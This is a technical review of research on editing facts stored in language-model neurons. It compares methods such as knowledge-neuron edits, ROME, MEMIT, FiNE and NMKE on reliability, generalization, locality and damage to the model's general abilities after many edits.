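An average of 0.17 means that at least five out of six field-of-work facts had no neuron that mattered for 70% of the wordings. The procedure found a few neurons for them only by lowering the requirement to about half of the wordings, so there is little reason to expect an edit to those neurons to work on the other half. For facts about which instrument a musician plays, the wordings shared far more neurons than the procedure needed.

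### Different wordings, different neurons

The filter is based on the assumption that every wording of a fact relies on some of the same neurons. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on GPT-2, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, using 27,610 ParaRel facts. Some of these researchers had earlier described backup neurons.

They selected neurons for each wording separately and calculated a consistency score for the fact:

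consistency = neurons selected for more than one wording / neurons selected for any wording

Suppose three wordings select neurons {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {B, F, G}. Two of the seven neurons appear more than once, so the score is 2/7, or about 0.29. A stricter version would count only neurons that every wording selects, which would give zero here. Chen and colleagues chose the lenient version so that a few selection errors would not make a fact look inconsistent.

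They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. One threshold was fixed at 0.1, so a fact counted as inconsistent if fewer than one in ten of the selected neurons were also selected for a second wording. The other was set by Otsu's method, a standard way of finding the cut that best separates a set of numbers into two groups.

| Model | Inconsistent facts, threshold 0.1 | Inconsistent facts, Otsu's threshold | Inconsistent by all three selection methods, threshold 0.1 |
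|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 59% | 42% |
| Llama-2-7b | 60% | 79% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8b | 84% | 77% | 77% |

The first two columns use Dai and colleagues' attribution score. The last column also requires agreement from two variants of integrated gradients. This makes the result less likely to be an artifact of one formula, but a weakness common to all integrated-gradient methods could still affect it.

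Even the facts that scored above the 0.1 threshold were not very consistent. They averaged 0.21 in GPT-2 and Llama-2 and 0.16 in Llama-3, so about four fifths of their neurons appeared for only one wording. The inconsistent group averaged 0.03 or 0.04.

Chen and colleagues also report a highly significant difference in score between the two groups. This adds little, because they formed the groups by splitting the facts at a threshold on that same score. Their more useful finding is that some facts were inconsistent at every threshold they tried, from 0.04 to 0.80, though the share changed with the threshold.

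A larger problem with the score is that it can be low even when all wordings of a fact share some neurons, because neurons specific to one wording can far outnumber the shared ones. If nine wordings each select the same four neurons plus ten of their own, the union contains 94 neurons. Only four of these appear more than once, so the score is 0.04 and the fact counts as inconsistent. Yet four neurons shared by all nine wordings are exactly what Dai and colleagues expected to find, and their filter would discard the other 90.

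Chen and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the neurons. For each wording of a fact, they suppressed and amplified the neurons selected for that wording, then did the same with the neurons selected for the fact's other wordings. Changing a wording's own neurons strongly affected the probability of its answer. For inconsistent facts, changing the other wordings' neurons had much less effect, even when all of them were changed together. The gap was smaller for consistent facts.

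### Editing through one wording

The same problem appeared after permanent edits. Chen and colleagues used the original replacement formula, but with both weights set to 2 instead of 1 and 8. The next table shows the results when they edited only the neurons selected for one wording. Each cell gives reliability, then generalization to the other wordings.

| Facts | GPT-2 | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3-8b |
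|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 53% → 40% | 30% → 39% | 30% → 29% |
| Inconsistent | 44% → 11% | 39% → 7% | 29% → 8% |

For inconsistent facts, most of the success disappeared when the question was reworded. Clearing the output vectors also generalized less well for inconsistent facts than for consistent ones. In Llama-3-8b, generalization with this method was 30% for consistent facts and 4% for inconsistent ones.

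These results differ from the benchmark scores. Since 60% of the facts in Llama-2-7b were inconsistent, the table implies overall reliability of about 35% and generalization of about 20%. In their comparison on Llama 2, Wang and colleagues found reliability of 28.95% and generalization of 28.43%. The difference probably comes partly from the test prompts, because ParaRel's hand-written patterns vary more than machine-made rewordings of a question. How the researchers selected the neurons may also matter.

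An obvious remedy is to edit the neurons for every known wording. This raises generalization, but it changes many more neurons for a single fact and does more damage. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a score that favours neurons with similar scores across the wordings:

0.7 × average score − 0.3 × standard deviation of the scores

A neuron that scores 0.1 on each of nine wordings has the same average as one that scores 0.9 on one wording and zero on the rest. The method gives the first a final score of 0.07 and the second about −0.015. It edits neurons whose final score is at least 0.3 times the highest, so only the first can qualify. The table shows the results for inconsistent facts in Llama-3-8b.

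| Neurons edited | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one wording | 29% | 8% | 86% | 8% |
| Those for any wording | 29% | 33% | 66% | 93% |
| Those with consistently high scores | 29% | 29% | 80% | 14% |

The third choice gets most of the improvement in generalization with a much smaller trade-off. Reliability stays at 29%, though, so better selection helped the edits carry over to other wordings but did not make them succeed more often on the original prompt.

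The comparison leaves out Dai and colleagues' complete procedure, which also filters for neurons that recur across wordings. Neither baseline in the table has that filter, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the new score selects better neurons than the old filter would have. The generalization test also appears to use the same wordings that supplied the scores, so the method may do worse on questions phrased in new ways.

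The improvement also raises a difficulty for Chen and colleagues' own account, which argues that the neurons for an inconsistent fact belong to the wording of the question and not to the fact. If that were entirely true, there would be few shared neurons to find, and editing the most consistent ones should not have raised generalization from 8% to 29%. Both results fit a more moderate reading, in which many facts have some neurons that help with several wordings, but selecting neurons from a single prompt mostly picks up neurons that don't.

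### What attention contributes

Chen and colleagues also tried to explain why different wordings activate different neurons. They propose that attention selects the neurons, because it determines what information from the rest of the prompt reaches the position where the model gives its answer. They call the whole account "query localization".

In one test, the researchers found the token positions that received the most attention in each attention head, then lowered or raised those attention scores. Lowering them made the knowledge neurons selected for that wording less active and the correct answer less probable. The activity of random neurons and neurons selected for other wordings changed much less. Raising the scores changed the answer's probability less than lowering them did. The researchers attribute this to the model having already selected the right neurons.

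Some effect is inevitable, since a neuron at the blank can only respond to the subject if attention has brought information about it there. The contrast between the wording's own neurons and the others is more informative. However, the controls were other neurons, and the researchers don't describe a control that changed the same amount of attention elsewhere. The experiment supports the idea that attention influences which neurons fire, but it doesn't identify which words in a question make the difference.

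Changing MLP output weights doesn't change this selection, so if a new wording activates different neurons instead of the edited ones, the edit has no effect. Chen and colleagues leave a method that also edits attention to future work. They suspect that the facts a model has learned best are the consistent ones, but they haven't tested this.

### Reversed facts and synonyms

Someone who edits a fact usually wants the change to carry over to related statements, as well as to rephrased questions. If the capital of Canada becomes Rome, the model should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada. Niu and colleagues tested the editing method ROME on such reversals, using ParaRel's two one-to-one relations, "capital" and "capital of". They also tested synonyms by changing a person's field of work, such as Anaxagoras's from philosophy to linguistics, and checking whether the model then called him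 a linguist.

| Model | Edited relation | Reliability | Follow-up test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.82% | Synonym | 52.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital of | 96.37% | Reversal | 23.71% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital | 99.79% | Reversal | 25.17% |
| Llama-2-7B | Field of work | 100% | Synonym | 58.36% |
| Llama-2-7B | Capital of | 100% | Reversal | 33.40% |
| Llama-2-7B | Capital | 100% | Reversal | 33.64% |

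ROME's reversal failures are unsurprising because it stores the new value under a key for "Canada", and a prompt beginning "Rome is the capital of" doesn't contain that name. GPT-2 XL continued this prompt with "Italy" both before and after the edit. The test is also somewhat unfair, because the edit did not tell the model that Rome had stopped being Italy's capital. A town that isn't already a capital would make a fairer test.

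The same mechanism explains another of their examples. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" in "To treat my toothache, I should see a dentist", GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache. It still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia", because those terms give the edited layer different keys.

The low synonym scores for field of work need another explanation, since the person's name stays the same. When ROME optimizes the new value, part of its objective is to preserve what the model predicts after the subject's name and "is a". Niu and colleagues' description suggests that they tested the edits with prompts of this form, such as "Anaxagoras is a". If so, part of ROME's objective was to prevent the change that the test counted as success.

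Niu and colleagues conclude that ROME changes associations between particular tokens rather than changing knowledge. Their results show that an edit can succeed on its own prompt without producing the consequences we would expect from someone who had learned the fact. But their table has no scores for the unedited models, so it's unclear how many of the successes on the follow-up tests came from the edits.

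### Portability

Yao and colleagues tested similar consequences by adding their three types of portability question to zsRE. For the one-step reasoning questions, they prompted the model for a fact linked to the new answer, then had GPT-4 turn that fact into a question.

The table gives the results for GPT-J. T-Patcher adds a neuron to the last MLP layer for each correction. IKE does not change the weights and instead puts the new fact in the prompt with some demonstrations.

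| Method | Subject renamed | Relation reversed | One reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.42% | 46.42% | 50.91% |
| MEND | 42.45% | 0.00% | 11.34% |
| MEMIT | 27.73% | 47.67% | 52.74% |
| Fine-tuning, unconstrained | 72.96% | 8.05% | 1.34% |
| T-Patcher | 96.65% | 33.62% | 3.10% |
| SERAC | 17.79% | 1.30% | 5.53% |
| IKE | 88.77% | 92.96% | 55.38% |

ROME's score fell from 94.90% on ordinary rewordings to 37.42% when the question used a different name for the subject. It did better on the reasoning questions, which fits its dependence on the name, because those questions still mention the subject. Its 46.42% on reversed questions is harder to explain by this mechanism and is well above the scores in Niu and colleagues' test. The two studies used different models and questions, and it is unclear which result is more typical. On the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, ROME's three scores were 44.57%,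 48.99% and 51.03%, so the extra parameters helped little.

Neither study ran these tests on neuron edits. Niu and colleagues tested only ROME, and Yao and colleagues included neuron edits in their main comparison but not in their portability comparison. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues' 2026 benchmark did test neuron edits on facts that should follow from an edit, but only in GPT-2 models, and even ROME did very badly under its scoring rule.

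Judging by its formula, a neuron edit might handle aliases better than ROME does, because the neurons respond at the blank, where "Éire" and "Ireland" may already have led to a similar internal state. Reversed and one-step questions should be much harder, because the edit writes the embedding of "Cork", while the correct answers are now "Ireland" and "the Lee". If the edited neurons fire at all on these questions, they push the model towards the wrong word. T-Patcher, which also acts through single neurons near the output, shows this pattern, with almost perfect results for renamed subjects and 3.10% for questions one reasoning step away.

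## What else changes in the model?

Besides the fact it targets, an edit can change other facts with the same relation (such as other countries' capitals), unrelated facts, and general abilities such as writing fluently or doing arithmetic. In BERT, neuron edits made both same-relation and unrelated facts moderately harder to predict. Ten neuron edits stopped Llama 2 from writing intelligible text. ROME's first few edits did much less damage to general ability, but they often changed other answers about the edited subject. About a hundred ROME edits also ruined the model.

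### Perplexity on BERT's other facts

After replacing a fact in BERT, Dai and colleagues measured how much perplexity rose on other facts.

| Rise in perplexity | Knowledge neurons edited | Random neurons edited |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with the same relation | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Facts with different relations | 7.2 | 4.3 |

The paper concludes that the edits have "little negative influence on other knowledge predictions", but elsewhere calls the influence "moderate". It gives no starting perplexities for this test. In its erasure experiment, perplexity on other relations started between 120 and 144. If it was similar here, the 7.2-point rise is 5% to 6%.

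Replacing a single fact by changing about four neurons did roughly as much harm as erasing a whole relation by clearing 20, which raised perplexity on the other relations by 6.6 points on average. If every further edit raised perplexity by another 5%, it would double after about 14 edits. Dai and colleagues don't report tests of several edits in the same model.

The rise of 8.4 within a relation is harder to interpret because BERT's starting perplexity differs between relations: it was 28 for citizenship and 2,279 for occupation. If the average weights all 34 relations equally, a 5% rise for occupation and place of birth alone would add 5.5 points to the average.

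Editing random neurons also does harm, and none of those edits succeeded, so comparing against them can't show that editing knowledge neurons is harmless. Editing knowledge neurons harms other facts in the same relation slightly less than editing random neurons does, and facts in other relations about two thirds more. The averages also include the half of the edits that left the original answer in place, which probably disturbed other facts less. A successful edit may therefore do more harm than the table suggests, and "moderate" is a fairer description of that harm.

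### How a shared neuron spreads an edit

Editing a neuron affects every text that activates it. Dai and colleagues' filter excludes only neurons shared by at least 10% of a relation's facts. In a relation with 816 facts, a neuron shared by 9% of them passes the filter, and editing it can affect about 73 facts.

In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) list tokens that such neurons favour. In Llama-3-8B, the neuron they scored highest for the fact that Italy hosted the 2022 ATP Finals, a tennis tournament, favours "France", "Italy", "Germany", "Ireland" and "India". Writing a new country into that neuron will probably affect the model's answers to questions about several of these countries.

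An edit's effect on a neighbouring fact depends on the sign of A, the edited neurons' total activation on the question about that fact. Suppose an edit changes Ireland's capital from Dublin to Cork, and someone then asks for the capital of France. In this invented example, the embeddings of any two cities overlap by 0.5, and other words' embeddings don't overlap with those of cities. The edit therefore adds 7.5A to Cork's logit, about 3.5A to every other city's, and nothing to other words'.

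| Total activation A | Paris | Cork | Other cities | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no effect) | 0.700 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| 0.4 | 0.754 | 0.005 | 0.214 | 0.027 |
| −0.4 | 0.537 | 0.000 | 0.152 | 0.311 |

With a positive activation, the edit makes cities in general more probable, including "Paris". The probability of "Cork" rises fivefold, but neither locality nor the perplexity of "Paris" would show that. With a negative activation, the edit makes every city less probable, and the probability of "Paris" falls by almost a quarter.

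Editing random neurons did more harm within a relation than across relations, possibly because of the sign of their activations. GELU gives most inactive neurons a slightly negative activation, so editing them makes words like the new answer a little less likely. On prompts with the same relation, those words include the correct answers. Knowledge neurons are more often positive on such prompts, which would offset some of the harm. Dai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

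### Other questions about the edited subject

ROME has the opposite weakness, because its key represents only the subject. For example, after an edit that changes the location of the next Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, the model might also answer "Los Angeles" to other questions about the Games.

Pan and colleagues edited models to give false answers for a set of Wikidata facts, then asked about the subjects' other attributes and counted how many answers stayed the same. After ROME edits, only 37.4% did in GPT-J, 49.1% in Llama-2-7B and 41.9% in Llama-3-8B. After MEMIT edits, the shares were 53.2%, 45.0% and 39.5%.

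An edit can cause wrong answers that differ from the new value. In one example, an edit changed the actress Jean Smart's occupation from voice actor to cello teacher. Llama-2 then gave her birthplace as Hradec Kralove in the Czech Republic after the ROME edit, and as Sárvár in Hungary after the MEMIT edit. She was born in Seattle. Perhaps the edit also introduces other things the model associates with cello teachers.

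Yao and colleagues found less damage of this kind. In their test, also on GPT-J, 78.94% of the answers about the subject's other attributes stayed the same after a ROME edit and 86.78% after a MEMIT edit. The two studies used different questions, which may explain the gap. In both, ROME changed a substantial share of these answers, and testing only with the unrelated questions in zsRE would not reveal those changes.

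Yao and colleagues also scored each method on unrelated questions with the edited statement placed in front, and on commonsense reasoning tasks. The table gives both scores.

| Method | Edited statement placed first | Commonsense tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.35% | 52.12% |
| MEMIT | 60.47% | 74.62% |
| MEND | 32.96% | 48.86% |
| Fine-tuning, unconstrained | 9.48% | 49.56% |
| T-Patcher | 17.56% | 75.03% |
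| SERAC | 39.18% | 74.84% |
| IKE | 66.04% | 75.33% |

IKE changes no weights, so its 75.33% on the commonsense tasks is a rough estimate of GPT-J's score before editing. Compared with that estimate, MEMIT left the score almost unchanged, while ROME, MEND and fine-tuning each lowered it by more than 20 points. The comparison does not include neuron edits.

### Many edits in a row

Someone maintaining a model would want to keep earlier edits while making new ones. In Yao and colleagues' test of successive edits, ROME degraded between 10 and 100 edits, while MEMIT declined less sharply over that range. MEND had declined significantly by the tenth edit. SERAC and T-Patcher, which leave the original weights unchanged, were generally stable.

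ROME's formula suggests why the damage accumulates. Suppose each edit changes the layer's output for an unrelated fact by 2% as much as for the fact being edited. After 100 edits, these changes add up to about 20% of a full edit if they point in unrelated directions, and to 200% if they all point the same way. ROME also doesn't protect the facts that earlier edits inserted, because it estimates C from ordinary Wikipedia text.

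In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) inserted CounterFact facts one after another, then ran standard benchmarks to measure the effect on general ability. The table shows Llama-2-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A dash means they report no result.

| Edits so far | Neuron edit | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
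| 10 | 0% | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| 20 | – | 44.2% | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| 50 | 0% | 27.0% | 45.7% | 45.9% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.1% | 44.3% | 45.8% |
| 500 | 0% | – | 0% | 45.8% |
| 1,000 | 0% | – | 0% | 45.7% |

MMLU offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. After 50 ROME edits, the model did little better than this. On a commonsense test with five options, its score fell from 59.2% to 20.3%, also about what guessing would score. A score of zero is worse than guessing and means the model no longer produced usable answers.

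The sample outputs confirm this. One question is how many downloads a program had in three months, and the correct answer is 366. The model answered correctly after 10 ROME edits, but it answered 9 after 50 edits and only repeated "4." after 100. After 10 neuron edits, it wrote strings such as "in the English in the English".

That output looks like what the neuron-edit formula would produce if it were applied to the wrong neuron. CounterFact includes edits about people's languages, so one of the ten new answers may have been "English". If the edited neuron was active on nearly all text, it would have pushed the model towards "English" at every position. Li and colleagues don't trace the cause, and they don't report results for fewer than ten neuron edits, so a single edit might have been enough to produce this output.

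Mistral-7B tolerated more neuron edits before its scores collapsed. After 10 edits, its MMLU score was still 62.3%, although its scores had fallen from 40.0% to 34.9% on arithmetic problems and from 69.5% to 65.4% on the commonsense test. After 50 edits, it scored zero on three of the four benchmarks and 1.6% on arithmetic. The difference between models was even larger with PMET, a variant of MEMIT, which preserved Llama-2-7B's scores through 1,000 edits but reduced Mistral-7B's to zero by the twentieth. A number of edits that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another.

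Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models and instruction-tuned models are damaged less by editing. The evidence on size is weak because it comes from Pythia models, whose MMLU scores were close to guessing before any edit. Their decline therefore mostly shows when they stopped producing valid answers. The evidence on instruction tuning is mixed. After 50 ROME edits, the instruction-tuned Mistral had lost 12 points on MMLU and the base model had lost 24. The chat and base versions of Llama 2, however, had nearly identical scores at every number of ROME edits tested, even on arithmetic, where the chat version was well ahead before editing.

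### A few weights can matter a great deal

Neuron edits change far fewer weights than ROME, which rewrites a whole matrix of about 45 million weights in Llama-2-7B. If each of Li and colleagues' neuron edits changed four output vectors, ten edits altered about 164,000 weights, less than half a per cent of that number. Yet the neuron edits broke the model, while ten ROME edits hardly affected its scores.

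The number of weights an edit changes is a poor guide to the damage, which depends on how much the layer's output changes and on how much text is affected. ROME's change mostly affects text about one subject, but if a neuron edit includes a neuron that is active on ordinary text, it adds a large fixed vector to the layer's output all the time.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports that zeroing as few as three neurons can make a model collapse, and that performance drops suddenly rather than gradually as these neurons are disrupted. A user might therefore see no warning before making an edit that breaks the model.

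*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identifies similar "keystone" neurons from only a few prompts. Zeroing them lowered scores on general knowledge, mathematics and programming far more than zeroing random neurons did. Replacing their activations with average values computed from general tasks also reduced scores on all four benchmarks to zero, so the model needs these activations to vary from token to token. Replacing their weights with those of nearby ordinary neurons caused a complete collapse too. This last result matters most for editing because it shows that changing neurons can break the model even without switching them off.

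The damage can grow more gradually when the suppressed neurons are tied to one skill. *RACE* (2026) selected neurons in Qwen3-4B that mattered for programming problems but not for ordinary text, and suppressed the highest-scoring ones in every layer. The table shows the model's accuracy on two sets of programming problems. The researchers used MBPP+ to select the neurons.

| Share of MLP neurons suppressed in each layer | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
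|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 82.3% |
| 0.10% | 82.9% | 75.9% |
| 0.25% | 75.6% | 64.3% |
| 0.50% | 40.2% | 59.3% |
| 0.75% | 23.2% | 33.9% |
| 1.00% | 1.2% | 3.2% |

This measures the loss of the targeted skill but not side effects on other skills. Tests that boost neurons on one task have the same limitation. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* doubles the output of helpful neurons and zeroes that of harmful ones, then measures performance on further examples of the task used to select them.

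None of these studies chose neurons for a particular fact, but they suggest a precaution for neuron edits. Before rewriting a neuron, an editor could zero it and check whether the model's perplexity on ordinary text rises sharply.

### Comparing edits that work equally well

A weak method can look safe because it changes little, as KE's high locality showed. Suppose method A succeeds on 20% of facts and changes 4% of unrelated answers on average, while method B succeeds on every fact and changes 10%. Method A has better locality. But if only its successful edits change unrelated answers, each of those edits changes 20% of them on average, twice as many as with method B.

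MEND's steady scores in Li and colleagues' table raise the same problem. Llama-2-7B kept its general ability through 1,000 MEND edits, but the table doesn't show how many of those edits still worked. In Yao and colleagues' test on another model, MEND's performance had already dropped significantly after 10 edits.

A fairer test would compare the methods' side effects at equal edit success. Researchers could vary each method's strength, for example by changing the 8 in the neuron-edit formula, plot the damage against the success rate, and compare the curves at the same success rate. Comparing only the facts that both methods edited successfully would take less work, but those facts may be easier to edit than the rest.

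Some published results allow this kind of comparison at success rates near 100%. On CounterFact with GPT-J, for example, unconstrained fine-tuning was as reliable as ROME but changed nearly all the answers about other subjects. For neuron-level editing, the results of Pan and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. Their method, FiNE, selects neurons and then optimizes the vectors it adds to their output weights. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B.

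| Method | Edits that succeeded | Answers about the subject's other attributes unchanged | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.1% | – | 607.1 |
| Standard neuron edit | 17.1% | 82.6% | 593.7 |
| ROME | 99.4% | 41.9% | 591.4 |
| MEMIT | 99.1% | 39.5% | 570.1 |
| FiNE | 100.0% | 90.5% | 567.1 |

FiNE, which edits selected neurons, succeeded about as often as ROME and preserved more than twice as many of the subject's other attributes, but the model's text became more repetitive. The same trade-off appeared in GPT-J and Llama-2-7B.

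The test favours neuron-level methods, however. Nearly all of its locality prompts concern the edited subject, where ROME is weakest. Fewer than 1% concern a different subject, so the test hardly covers the main weakness of neuron edits, which can spread to other subjects with the same relation. A balanced comparison would need both kinds of question.

The standard neuron edit can't be part of the comparison because its success rate is too low. After these edits, the model gave the intended answer less often than before. This also happened in the other two models, though in GPT-J the difference was within the margin of error. Pan and colleagues mark the method's locality scores as invalid for this reason, but the scores are still evidence of harm. The edits changed about 17% of the answers about other attributes in Llama-3-8B, 20% in GPT-J and 26% in Llama-2-7B.

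## Does optimizing the change to selected neurons work better?

Training the change works far better than calculating it with the original formula. FiNE, Pan and colleagues' method, also edits a few selected neurons, but adjusts their output vectors until the model gives the new answer. It succeeded on at least 99.8% of edits in three models, while the standard neuron edit succeeded on 17% to 21%. The same training applied to random neurons succeeded on 86% to 100% of edits, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on finding the right neurons. The low reliability in the benchmarks therefore seems to come mainly from the crude formula rather than from editing individual neurons.

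### How FiNE chooses and changes neurons

FiNE scores a neuron by how much it adds directly to the logit of the old answer:

score = a (v · w)

Here, a is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, v is its output vector, and w is the vector that the model uses to score the answer token. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an overlap v · w of 0.4 scores 0.8. The calculation takes one run of the model and no gradients. Like Yu and Ananiadou's score, it leaves out effects that pass through later blocks. It also doesn't account for competing answers, so a neuron that adds 0.8 to the logit of every city scores as high as one that adds 0.8 only to "Dublin".

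Pan and colleagues take the five highest-scoring neurons for each token of the old answer, which gives about 20 neurons per fact, mostly in the higher layers. They exclude the last three layers. FiNE then adds a separate vector to each selected neuron's output vector and trains all these vectors together to minimize

L = L_edit + L_KL + 10 L_pen

L_edit is the negative log probability of the new answer. L_KL penalizes changes to what the model predicts at earlier positions in the same prompt, such as after "The capital of". L_pen discourages the model from repeating the new answer. This term adds 6.9 to the total if the model gives "Cork" a probability of 0.5 right after writing "Cork", and 0.1 if the probability is 0.01. Training stops when the new answer's probability reaches 0.9, or after 50 steps.

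### Separating selection from training

The main test used WikiData_counterfact, a set of false facts from the KnowEdit benchmark, and edited one fact at a time. The table shows the results for two of the three models. "Subject renamed" is how often the edited model answered with the new object when the question used another name for the subject. "Other attributes kept" is how often the model's answers about the subject's other attributes stayed the same after the edit.

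| Method | GPT-J reliability | GPT-J subject renamed | GPT-J other attributes kept | Llama-2-7B reliability | Llama-2-7B subject renamed | Llama-2-7B other attributes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.5% | 21.7% | – | 27.0% | 27.8% | – |
| Standard neuron edit | 18.1% | 17.9% | 80.2% | 21.3% | 21.8% | 73.7% |
| FiNE's training, random neurons | 85.6% | 60.8% | 85.0% | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |
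| FiNE | 99.8% | 90.6% | 84.2% | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| ROME | 99.2% | 74.1% | 37.4% | 98.7% | 72.2% | 49.1% |

In GPT-J, trained changes to random neurons were 67.5 points more reliable than the standard neuron edit, and selecting the neurons added another 14.2 points. In Llama-2-7B, selection added one point. In Llama-3-8B, it added nothing because trained changes to random neurons were already 100% reliable.

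Selection mattered more when the question used another name for the subject, raising the score on those questions by 30 points in GPT-J, 16 in Llama-2-7B and 11 in Llama-3-8B. This is probably because training can make almost any neuron produce the new answer on the training prompt, but only some neurons respond similarly when the name changes.

The experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of optimizing the change from the effect of selecting different neurons, since FiNE and the standard neuron edit differ in both. A cleaner design would optimize the changes to neurons selected by Dai and colleagues' attribution score, and apply the old formula to FiNE's neurons. Pan and colleagues report neither combination.

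The ablations give less support to the idea that precise selection protects other knowledge. Editing random neurons preserved the subject's other attributes slightly better than editing selected ones in GPT-J, and scored only 3 to 6 points lower in the two Llama models. Another test covered relations with several correct answers, where an edit to one answer should leave the others in place. Editing random neurons did better on this test in GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, but worse in Llama-3-8B.

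Edited GPT-J wrote more fluent text when FiNE could not change the last three layers. Its fluency score was 612.3 before any edit, 545.7 after edits that excluded those layers, and 451.3 after edits that could include them. With those layers excluded, removing L_KL or L_pen made little difference.

### Does ROME follow the subject and neglect the relation?

Pan and colleagues designed FiNE because ROME and MEMIT damage other answers about the edited subject. After an edit with either method, the model often gave the new object even when the question was about a different relation.

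In one example, researchers edited Llama-2-7B to give Galician instead of Russian as the official language of the Soviet Union. When prompted for the Soviet capital, the model gave A Coruña, a city in Galicia, after the ROME edit, but still gave Moscow after the FiNE edit.

FiNE's advantage here doesn't come only from editing higher layers. When the researchers restricted it to layer 5 of Llama-2-7B, the layer that ROME edits, the model kept 80.2% of its answers about other attributes, far more than after ROME edits. FiNE changes about 97,000 weights in this model, a tiny fraction of what ROME changes. Editing random neurons also preserved most of these answers, so changing only a few neurons may matter more for this kind of locality than changing exactly the right ones.

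These tests hardly cover other subjects, so they don't show whether FiNE's edits spread to other facts with the same relation.

### How far a FiNE edit carries

FiNE's edits had weaker effects on facts that should change along with the edited one. GPT-J's accuracy on statements that follow logically from the edit rose only from 14.8% before the edit to 17.5%. Its accuracy on questions that require reasoning with the new fact rose from 18.6% to 37.4%. IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, reached 59.0% and 61.5%.

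On zsRE, the standard neuron edit again made all three models less likely to give the intended answer, while FiNE's reliability was at least 99.7%. FiNE scored only 50% to 60% when the subject was renamed, though ROME scored lower, at 33% to 46%. These tests change only the subject's name, so they don't measure how well FiNE would handle ParaRel's varied wordings.

The researchers also inserted 100 to 800 facts into GPT-J. ROME failed even at 100. FiNE did worse than with single edits but still worked, and it came close to MEMIT on four of the measures. All the FiNE results come from the team that developed it.

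### Thousands of successive edits

A developer who keeps a model up to date needs edits that still work after later ones. *Edit Less, Achieve More* (Liu, Sun et al., 2025) combines neuron selection with AlphaEdit, which limits each change to directions that known facts barely use. Its method, NMKE, computes AlphaEdit's update to the output weights, then applies it only to the output vectors of selected neurons. The two methods otherwise use the same optimization procedure, so AlphaEdit serves as a baseline without neuron selection.

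NMKE uses a version of Yu and Ananiadou's score that amplifies a neuron's contribution, for example tenfold, before measuring how much it raises the answer's log probability. It looks for "knowledge-general" neurons, which have positive scores on many prompts, and "knowledge-specific" neurons, which score very highly on one. A neuron that scores 0.1 on each of three prompts would be knowledge-general, while one that scores 0.9 on the first and below zero on the others would be knowledge-specific.

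The number of neurons selected varies from edit to edit. For the specific neurons, NMKE converts each neuron's highest score into a share q of the layer's total and calculates the normalized entropy

H = −(1/log d) Σ q log q

where d is the number of neurons in the layer. H is 1 when all the shares are equal and 0 when one neuron has everything. The method selects a fraction cH + b of the neurons, with c and b set in advance, so evenly spread scores lead to a larger selection. It uses a similar calculation for the general neurons.

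Liu and colleagues define the scores over a batch of prompts, but their main experiment edits one fact at a time, with a batch size of 1. Unless each edit comes with several wordings of the prompt, the count of positive scores can only be 0 or 1, which makes the distinction harder to follow.

The method also selects many more neurons than the paper's title would lead readers to expect. In Llama-3-8B, it left about 6,072 to 7,320 neurons editable in each of five layers, or 42% to 51% of each layer. FiNE edits about 20 neurons in the whole model.

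The next table shows the results on zsRE with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives reliability, generalization to reworded prompts and locality, in percent.

| Successive edits | AlphaEdit | NMKE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 / 98 / 97 | 93 / 90 / 95 |
| 100 | 99 / 95 / 86 | 95 / 95 / 86 |
| 1,000 | 93 / 84 / 58 | 95 / 85 / 77 |
| 2,000 | 32 / 28 / 6 | 94 / 85 / 71 |
| 3,000 | 17 / 14 / 2 | 92 / 81 / 68 |
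| 5,000 | 2 / 2 / 0 | 86 / 74 / 59 |

AlphaEdit was slightly better for small numbers of edits but collapsed between 1,000 and 2,000. The standard neuron edit, included as a baseline, had 14% reliability after 10 edits, 2% after 100 and zero after 500. ROME and MEMIT fell to 10% or less by 100 edits.

On CounterFact, AlphaEdit still generalized better than NMKE after 1,000 edits, 76% to 65%. After 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit's reliability was 22%, compared with 98% for NMKE. But NMKE's locality had fallen to 38% by then, meaning that 62% of the answers that should have stayed the same had changed.

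NMKE also preserved general ability for longer. After 3,000 zsRE edits, the model edited with NMKE scored 59% on MMLU and 64% on arithmetic problems, while the one edited with AlphaEdit scored 26% and zero. After 5,000 edits, the NMKE model's scores had fallen to 53% on MMLU and 40% on arithmetic.

NMKE's advantage over AlphaEdit depends on the model. After 2,000 zsRE edits to GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit had 89% reliability and NMKE had 90%. In Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit had 92% and NMKE had 96%. AlphaEdit didn't collapse in either model, so most of the evidence for a large benefit comes from Llama-3.

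### Do the selected neurons matter, or only the smaller update?

Updating half of a layer's neurons changes the weights less than updating all of them, whichever half is chosen. After 2,000 edits, the average distance between the old and new weight vectors in layer 8 was 0.60 with NMKE and 1.29 with AlphaEdit. To show that the choice of neurons helps, Liu and colleagues would need to compare their selection with a random one of the same size, which their ablations don't do.

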